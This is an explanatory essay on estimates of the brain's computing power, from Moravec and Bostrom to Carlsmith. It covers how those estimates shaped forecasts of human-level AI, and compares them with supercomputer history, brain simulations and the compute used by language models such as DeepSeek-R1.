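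Bostrom's position fell between the estimates based on counting and those based on function. His lower bound of 10^14 depends on the same efficient programs as Moravec's estimate, but he thought programmers might learn to write them only after building a human-level AI by simulating individual neurons.

The retina is an exception to this because researchers knew what its output should be, so they could write edge-detection programs long before anyone could simulate a brain. Nobody knows what the output should be for most groups of cortical neurons, and a programmer who tried a shortcut there might need a working simulation of the rest of the brain to see whether it had done any harm. Bostrom's warning is therefore reasonable for anyone trying to copy the brain.

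Moravec did not intend to copy the brain. In his reply to Sandberg, he wrote that robots seemed to do much better with control and learning systems more specialised than neural networks. The brain's very slow components limit the solutions it can use, but a robot with a fast processor doesn't have that limit. A programmer who takes this approach doesn't have to work out what each group of neurons does, but the retina is then a weaker guide to how much computing the program will need.

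The small neuron model that Spieler and colleagues developed in 2023 is more elaborate than the units Bostrom had in mind, and running it for every neuron in the cortex would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Bostrom's upper bound of 10^17 is close to this only because the high firing rate he assumed compensated for operations he had not counted.

His lower bound is weaker. He thought human-level AI would probably need at least about 10^14 operations per second, though he conceded that very advanced optimisation might reduce the figure. But the same retina data give 10^12 when scaled by number of neurons. Carlsmith also points out that methods based on the brain don't directly reveal the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's.

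In their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom treat the disagreement as a difference in levels of detail. They class the retina estimates of Moravec and Merkle as models of neuron populations, and those of Kurzweil and Freitas as networks of spiking neurons. A population model has 10^13 connections, each needing one operation 100 times per second, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s. A spiking network has 10^15 connections, each needing ten operations 1,000 times per second, for a total of 10^19 FLOP/s, although the roadmap prints 10^18.

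The two products differ by a factor of 10,000. The number of connections contributes a factor of 100, and the operations and the time steps contribute a factor of 10 each. The time steps are again a choice, since a program that handled each connection only when a spike arrived, about once per second, would need 10^16 FLOP/s for the same network.

Counting still smaller parts gives a total far above the usual range. The roadmap cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that the brain's computing elements might include up to 10^17 protein molecules, which leads to an estimate of 10^23 FLOP/s. AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 and does not consider all of them credible.

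### Whether the methods agreed independently

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Merkle's article contains all three methods, but they shared sources. One textbook supplied both the brain's power consumption and the firing rate, and another supplied the neuron counts and the properties of myelin. Merkle also cited Moravec's *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for his comments.

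The shared textbooks are not a serious problem, since nothing about the brain's power consumption forces the energy method to match the synapse count. The guessed distance between synapses is a bigger problem, because using a tenth of a millimetre instead of one millimetre would have raised Merkle's energy limit to 2 × 10^16 synaptic events per second. Nothing suggests that he chose the distance to make the results fit, but he had no measurement to rule out other values.

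His three methods gave results from 10^12 to 10^16. He concluded with a range of 10^13 to 10^16, which left out the lowest part of his retina estimate.

The synapse counts were even less independent. Bostrom thanked Sandberg and Hanson for suggestions on earlier versions of his paper, and he and Sandberg both used 100 signals per second. Before Witham posted his estimate to the Extropians list in 1997, he mentioned that he had predicted in the late 1970s when computers would be able to simulate a brain. Another member, Hara Ra, replied that he had done the same calculation with the same result, and wondered how many others had too. People who put similar round numbers into the same formula will get similar answers whether or not the numbers are right.

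Later writers also repeated the estimates, which can make them look better supported than they are. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, for example, takes its figure for the brain directly from Moravec.

Moravec's memory check assumed one byte per synapse and one instruction per second for every byte, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate of 1 Hz. That rate is far more realistic than those Bostrom and Kurzweil used, but Moravec got it from the design of computers rather than recordings of neurons. The match between his memory and retina estimates also depends on his scaling ratio of 100,000. With the ratio he used in 1988, the retina estimate would have been a tenth of the memory estimate.

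A more independent test would measure the function of a different part of the nervous system. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that researchers had reproduced the function of the early stages of hearing, and that the resulting estimate for the whole brain agreed with Moravec's 10^14. Errors about the size of the retina cannot have affected this estimate, but it still depends on how closely sensory tissue resembles the rest of the brain. Bostrom did not give the inputs or the scaling ratio used.

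## How the choice of estimate moved the forecast dates

The forecasters disagreed about the brain by a factor of ten thousand, but this moved their dates by only a decade or two. They expected computers to keep doubling in speed at a steady rate, so a higher estimate for the brain only meant waiting for a few more doublings:

delay = doubling time × log2(higher estimate ÷ lower estimate).

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings needed to reach it. Thirteen doublings multiply a speed by 8,192 and fourteen multiply it by 16,384, so a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings.

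| Ratio between estimates | Doublings | Delay at 12 months | Delay at 18 months | Delay at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |

### How the forecasters reached their dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching the estimate of 10^14 would take 6.1 doublings, ending in early 2004 if each doubling took 12 months or early 2007 if each took 18. He forecast 2004 to 2008. Reaching the estimate of 10^17 would take 16 doublings, ending around the start of 2014 or 2022 at the same two rates. For that estimate he forecast 2015 to 2024.

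Those later dates relied on Moore's law, which Bostrom took to mean a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. He thought it probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012. With better inputs, namely the measured number of synapses and a firing rate of 1 Hz, his upper estimate falls to 1.7 × 10^15, and the same calculation gives earlier dates of 2008 to 2013.

Bostrom also made "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to build AI on them. If 10^14 operations per second were enough, supercomputers would be ready before that knowledge was, so lowering the estimate further would not make the forecast date any earlier. If AI needed 10^17, the hardware would be ready after the knowledge, and the date would depend on the estimate.

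Moravec raised his estimate from 10^13 to 10^14 between 1988 and 1998, mainly by scaling from the retina by volume, but his date hardly changed. By his later account, he first expected 10^13 in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and then 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, though the 1998 article puts the latter in the 2020s. The new target required a hundred times as much speed per dollar, which would have added 13 years if speeds doubled every two years. But the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected. The doubling time had shortened from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s.

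The assumed doubling time could affect the forecast date more than the brain estimate did. A personal computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, 20 doublings short of Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Personal computers would reach that speed in 2017 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2027 if it took 18 months and in 2037 if it took 24 months. Grace notes that in 2009 Moravec postponed the date to 20 or 30 years ahead because he thought costs had been falling more slowly. Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so he was assuming a doubling time of 18 to 27 months.

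Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, used an estimate 200 times Moravec's but reached a slightly earlier date. He started with specialized neural-network chips, which in 1997 performed 2 billion connection calculations per second for $2,000. Reaching his estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second would take 23 doublings, or until 2020 at one doubling every 12 months. Elsewhere the book gives 2019 for a $1,000 machine. An ordinary personal computer would take until 2025, because general-purpose calculations cost more.

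Kurzweil called his figure for the brain "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. Those estimates would have moved his forecast from 2020 to between 2010 and 2017 by his method. He kept the 2020 date in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

### Which computer has to match the brain

Forecasters also had to choose which kind of computer to compare with the brain. They chose the fastest supercomputer, a machine that AI researchers could afford, or a personal computer.

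| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 machine | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputer | By about 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
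| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Machine for AI researchers | Up to ten years later |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Supercomputer | About 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 machine | 2019 or 2020 |

Moravec's first two forecasts used the same estimate for the brain. In 1974 he imagined connecting a million single-chip computers in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this, so he based his forecast on a supercomputer instead, which moved the date by about 15 years.

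The delay formula also works for prices if cheap and expensive machines give about the same speed per dollar. Moravec put the price of a top supercomputer in 1998 at about $20 million, or 20,000 times his $1,000 target. That ratio is 14.3 doublings, which take about 14 years if each takes 12 months and 21 years if each takes 18 months. Choosing the personal computer instead of the supercomputer therefore delayed the forecast slightly more than switching from the lowest usual estimate of the brain's processing power to the highest.

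AI researchers also had less money to spend on computers over time, and by the late 1980s their machines cost a thousandth as much as those of the 1960s. The drop in price offset ten doublings of computing power per dollar, or 20 years of progress at two years per doubling, which is why their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS for so long.

Moravec chose a price limit of $1,000 so that a machine would cost less than a person, but this limit looks too low. Grace calculated that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour. A computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. Using $1 million instead of $1,000 makes Moravec's date a little over a decade earlier.

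Grace also compared hourly costs at 2015 prices. Computing at the rate Moravec estimated for the brain would cost about $3 an hour, so it would have become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Computing at Kurzweil's later estimate of 10^16 would cost $1,000 an hour and fall to $100 in about 2019. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300 after converting Moravec's MIPS to FLOP/s, and the dates differ by ten years.

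### When computers reached each speed

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since June 1993. It ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The table gives the first list on which the fastest machine passed each power of ten.

| Level, FLOP/s | Date of list | Machine | Measured speed, FLOP/s |
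|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 3.6 × 10^13 |
| 10^14 | June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 | June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 |
| 10^16 | November 2011 | K computer | 1.05 × 10^16 |
| 10^17 | June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 10^18 | June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Supercomputers took 16 years to get from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, between the 13 and 20 years the formula gives. They passed both of Bostrom's levels within the periods he predicted, and reached Kurzweil's level of 2 × 10^16 in June 2013, about three years later than he predicted. These comparisons treat one FLOP as equal to one of each forecaster's operations, which is only roughly true.

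Progress has slowed since then. The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2008, every 17 months from 2008 to 2018, and every 23 months from 2018 to 2026. The Chinese machine LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At the recent pace, a tenfold difference between estimates of the brain's processing power moves the forecast date by more than six years. Leitl's estimate of 10^20 operations per second, one of the highest of the 1990s, is 45 times LineShine's speed, and supercomputers would not reach it until about 2037.

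Linpack may also make supercomputers look too fast for this comparison. Xinhua reports that LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on a second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, which is a hundredth of its Linpack speed. In this test, the computer spends much more of its time moving data between memory and processors, as it probably would when running a program that follows trillions of synapses. By that measure, the leading supercomputer of 2026 has only just passed Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

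The speed of cheap hardware depends heavily on numerical precision. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at $999, has 10,752 processing units. Each can do two 32-bit operations per cycle at 2.62 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The card's peak is about 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and about 9 × 10^14 with the 4-bit numbers that some AI programs use. Going from 64 bits to 4 bits raises the speed a thousandfold, as much as ten years of progress would if speed doubled every 12 months.

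Going by these peak speeds, about $1,000 of hardware reached Moravec's estimate in the decade he predicted. His 10^14 instructions per second convert to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the card exceeds that with 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil's date of 2019 or 2020 was too early, because his estimate of 2 × 10^16 is about 350 times the card's 32-bit speed and about 20 times its 4-bit speed. The 4-bit speed may be the fairer comparison for his estimate, since synaptic weights seem to have low precision, but real programs rarely reach peak speed.

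### Whether computing speed was what held AI back

All these dates are for hardware. Moravec went further and argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He pointed to chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where progress had followed computer speed.

Hanson objected in March 1998 that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they believed slow processors limited progress there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought progress was slow because people still had to encode an enormous amount of knowledge. If they were right, faster computers would not necessarily help with those problems.

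Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10^14 operations per second, but he said that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the rate of progress. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the experiments and data that larger systems would need.

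This did not fully answer Hanson, but Moravec's article contained better evidence. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything that way. Faster computers had therefore reduced the knowledge that people had to supply, at least in text recognition. In 1998 it was still unknown whether the same would happen with common sense or abstract reasoning.

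Hanson also tested Moravec's claim by asking whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs. Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would multiply each one's computing power by 100, "about a seven year advantage", but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that those laboratories would still be better off. By the formula, they would have ten times their original computing power, a lead of more than three years.

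Moravec then made a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The researchers succeed in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest share the computers, they succeed in year 19. The date moves to year 17 with 125 researchers and year 14 with ten. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would bring these dates forward by about a year at most.

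Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, since many discoveries depend on luck. Hanson answered that the model needed a rule for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

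## Tests against brain simulations and working AI systems

Estimates of how much computing power is enough to match a person are hard to test. If a computer running at 10^14 operations per second did everything a person can do, that would prove 10^14 is enough and that any higher estimate is too high. If it failed, nobody could tell whether it was too slow or had the wrong program, so a failure can rarely show that an estimate is too low. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^17 FLOP/s in 2018 without matching a person, but this didn't refute any estimate, because nobody had a suitable program to run on it.

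Two sorts of program provide some evidence. Simulations copy the brain's parts, and AI systems copy some of what people do with their brains.

### What simulations cost

In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a real-time simulation of a human brain would need at different levels of detail.

| What the simulation tracks | Number of parts | Processing, FLOP/s | Memory, bytes |
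|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between populations of neurons | 10^13 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Connections between spiking neurons | 10^15 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Electrical state of each small stretch of neuron | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each stretch | 10^18 | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Positions and states of proteins | 10^21 | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

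Every row describes the same brain, but from the first row to the last the processing grows by 28 orders of magnitude and the memory by only about 13. Processing grows more because smaller parts change faster as well as being more numerous. The program updates populations of neurons 100 times per second and molecules 10^15 times per second, a difference that accounts for 13 of the 28 orders of magnitude.

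The roadmap's appendix gives a much lower figure for a detailed electrical model, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This figure is based on 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 1,200 operations per second per compartment. But the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21, much closer to the table's figure.

The cost also depends on how the program handles time. With fixed time steps, simulating one second of activity costs:

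(cost of updating a neuron × N ÷ dt) + (cost of delivering a spike × N × F × p),

where N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a time step in seconds, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a rate of 1 Hz and 10,000 synapses each, the program makes 8.6 × 10^14 neuron updates and delivers 8.6 × 10^14 spikes. Shortening the steps to 0.01 milliseconds raises the updates to 8.6 × 10^15, though the simulated brain does no more than before.

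The computing power a simulation needs therefore depends on how much detail its programmers chose to include. Finding the minimum requires knowing which details the brain's performance depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changed. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

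### Simulations that researchers have run

Two early simulations in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap show how much the computation required depends on the level of detail chosen. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days and used about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles, or 350 per synapse. By 2006 another group had simulated 22 million neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer. Simulating one second took 5,942 seconds at a nominal 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 6 million operations per synapse.

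To simulate the 3.3 × 10^14 synapses of the human cortex in real time, Izhikevich's program would need roughly 10^17 operations per second and the IBM group's would need 2 × 10^21. The IBM group divided each neuron into six compartments and tracked three changing quantities at every synapse. The calculation also uses the supercomputer's nominal speed, so some of the difference is probably idle time.

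Bostrom hoped for better evidence from Blue Brain, a project that IBM and a Swiss institute launched in 2005 to build a detailed replica of a column of cortex. In a postscript that year, he noted that the replica would simulate 10,000 neurons using 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and scaled this to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His own figure of 10^11 neurons gives 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s instead. He thought the project's success would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence needs. It would be an upper bound because a less detailed model might work as well.

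The evidence is not yet available. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 Blue Brain model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons. Software inferred its wiring largely from where the branches of different neurons come close together. The model reproduces some recorded activity, such as responses to whisker movements, but this is far from intelligence.

Simulations with simpler neurons have reached the scale of the human brain. In 2023, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

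That speed is close to Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, but it measures how fast the computer worked, not how much computing a second of brain activity takes. A simulation that runs ten times slower than the brain would need a computer ten times as fast to run in real time.

The simulation also used only about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it ran on, which is 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Much of the difficulty is in moving data. The average message carrying spikes between processors was 357 bytes long, while the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran into similar limits with a model of the macaque's visual cortex. The model has 24 billion synapses and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 processors. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, those processors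 could have done about 2 million operations per synapse for every simulated second.

Memory has also become scarcer relative to speed. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Figures from Zanichelli and colleagues imply that Japan's Earth Simulator had about 0.24 bytes per FLOP/s in 2004, and that El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s, has 0.003. A computer with El Capitan's ratio of memory to speed, running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, would have 3 × 10^11 bytes, about a thousandth of a byte for each synapse in the cortex.

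Programmers can save memory by using a random-number formula to regenerate synapses each time a neuron fires, as Izhikevich did. Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% this way in a test on part of their brain model. But the method only works if the synapses never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. Their model has fixed synapses anyway, and they demonstrated the model by comparing its firing patterns in normal and epileptic conditions. The simulation shows that a computer can run a brain-sized network of simple neurons, but it doesn't show what such a network could do.

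The best test of simple neuron models against behaviour comes from the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Shiu and colleagues built a model in 2024 from the fly's wiring diagram, with over 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and one adjustable number that sets the strength of all synapses. The group checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91% were correct. At 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, updating the neurons takes 5 × 10^8 to 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or 5 to 50 times the 100 MIPS that Moravec gave a housefly. The result suggests that much of a fly's behaviour depends more on wiring than on the fine detail of its neurons, though feeding and grooming are fairly simple and the model does not learn.

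Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated that simulating a mouse brain would take 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. The low figure is for integrate-and-fire neurons and the high one for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would take 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing synapses only when spikes arrive could cut this by a factor of about 100, to between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Neither version could form lasting memories.

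### Carlsmith's estimate

For his 2020 study, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, but he did not run a simulation. The "mechanistic" method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what people can do. The "functional" method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, as Moravec did. The "limit" method uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle to set a maximum. The "communication" method, which he only sketched, starts from how much information the brain moves around.

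He considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, based mainly on the mechanistic method. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his own degrees of belief and assume the right software and a computer with enough memory and communication speed. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

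His range is the same range that contained most of the 1990s estimates, even though researchers had since counted the brain's neurons and found much lower firing rates. The inputs used to calculate the top of the range changed a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

| | Bostrom's upper bound, 1998 | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
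| Spikes per second at each | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per synaptic event | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The lower firing rate cuts the upper figure by a factor of 100, but 20 times as many operations per event and twice as many synapses raise it by a factor of 40. Physiologists can measure a firing rate with electrodes, but they have no comparable way to measure how many operations a program needs for each synaptic event, because that depends on what the program can safely leave out. Each newly discovered mechanism in neurons might matter, and ruling it out requires showing that a brain would perform just as well without it. Carlsmith thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones, but it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

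He gave the functional method less weight, partly because nobody is sure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The visual cortex is more typical brain tissue, but researchers know less about what it does. The method's estimates for the whole brain also range from 10^12 to 10^19, depending on the retina model and the scaling ratio, which is a much wider range than the mechanistic method gives. He still took estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

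### What working AI systems show

AI systems allow a test that requires no knowledge of neurons. If a program does a task as well as people do, the computing power it uses is enough for that task. Moravec rated Deep Blue's chess in much the same way, but today's language models can do far more of the work that people do for a living.

The calculation is simple for an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses, so each token takes:

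2 × 3.7 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^10 floating-point operations.

At 50 tokens per second, R1 needs 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, plus some more for attention over long texts. A model with 10^11 active parameters would need 10^13 at the same speed, which matches Moravec's 1988 estimate for the whole brain.

DeepSeek reported that R1 outperformed 96% of the human participants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A few trillion operations per second is therefore enough to solve contest problems better than most people who enter. Bostrom thought human-level intelligence would probably need at least 10^14, about 27 times as much.

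R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so the total work matters as well as the speed. Suppose a problem takes it 20,000 tokens, or 1.5 × 10^15 operations, and takes a person half an hour. A computer running at 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s would finish in the same time. But if the model needed 100 attempts to find a correct answer, the computer would have to run at 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s to keep pace.

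The strongest models of late 2026 can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for them. If such a model had 10^12 active parameters, one copy writing 50 tokens per second would need 10^14 FLOP/s, and 100 copies would need 10^16 FLOP/s.

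These results make it hard to argue that programming or mathematics requires a neuron-by-neuron simulation, but they do not measure the brain's processing power. The comparison has the same problem as Moravec's comparison with Kasparov, because nobody knows how much of the brain a programmer uses to program. R1's 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be about 4% of the processing power of a brain that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 0.04% of one that runs at 10^16.

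Text also leaves out much of what Moravec thought brains were mainly for. A person catching a ball has to see, predict and move within a fraction of a second, while a language model can pause between words without harm. According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture. At ten pictures per second that is 10^11 FLOP/s, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the retina, and the network only names what is in the picture. A fair test of the whole-brain estimates would need a robot that could do ordinary physical work as well as a person, using a known amount of computing.

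The hardware also needs enough memory and memory bandwidth. The RTX 5080 graphics card can do 32-bit arithmetic 15 times as fast as R1 requires, but it has only 16 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs 671 gigabytes, so it would take 42 cards to hold it. For each token, the computer must read 37 gigabytes of parameters from memory. The card can read 960 gigabytes per second, so even with enough memory, it could generate only 26 tokens per second for one user.

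Companies that run such models get around this by batching, which means reading each parameter once and using it for many users' text at the same time. This brings the cost per user closer to what the operation count suggests. A robot working alone has only one stream of input to process, so it cannot batch and would need much faster memory than its operation count suggests.

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. ResNet-152 took about 10^19 operations to train, a billion times what it uses on one picture. Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate for the brain partly because of this link between the computing used to run a system and to train it. The estimate was an input to Ajeya Cotra's work on when developers could afford to train advanced systems.

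DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token, three times as many as producing a token takes, for a total of about 3.3 × 10^24. Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 30 years, a thirtieth of the training total, and a computer would need about a thousand years to train the model.
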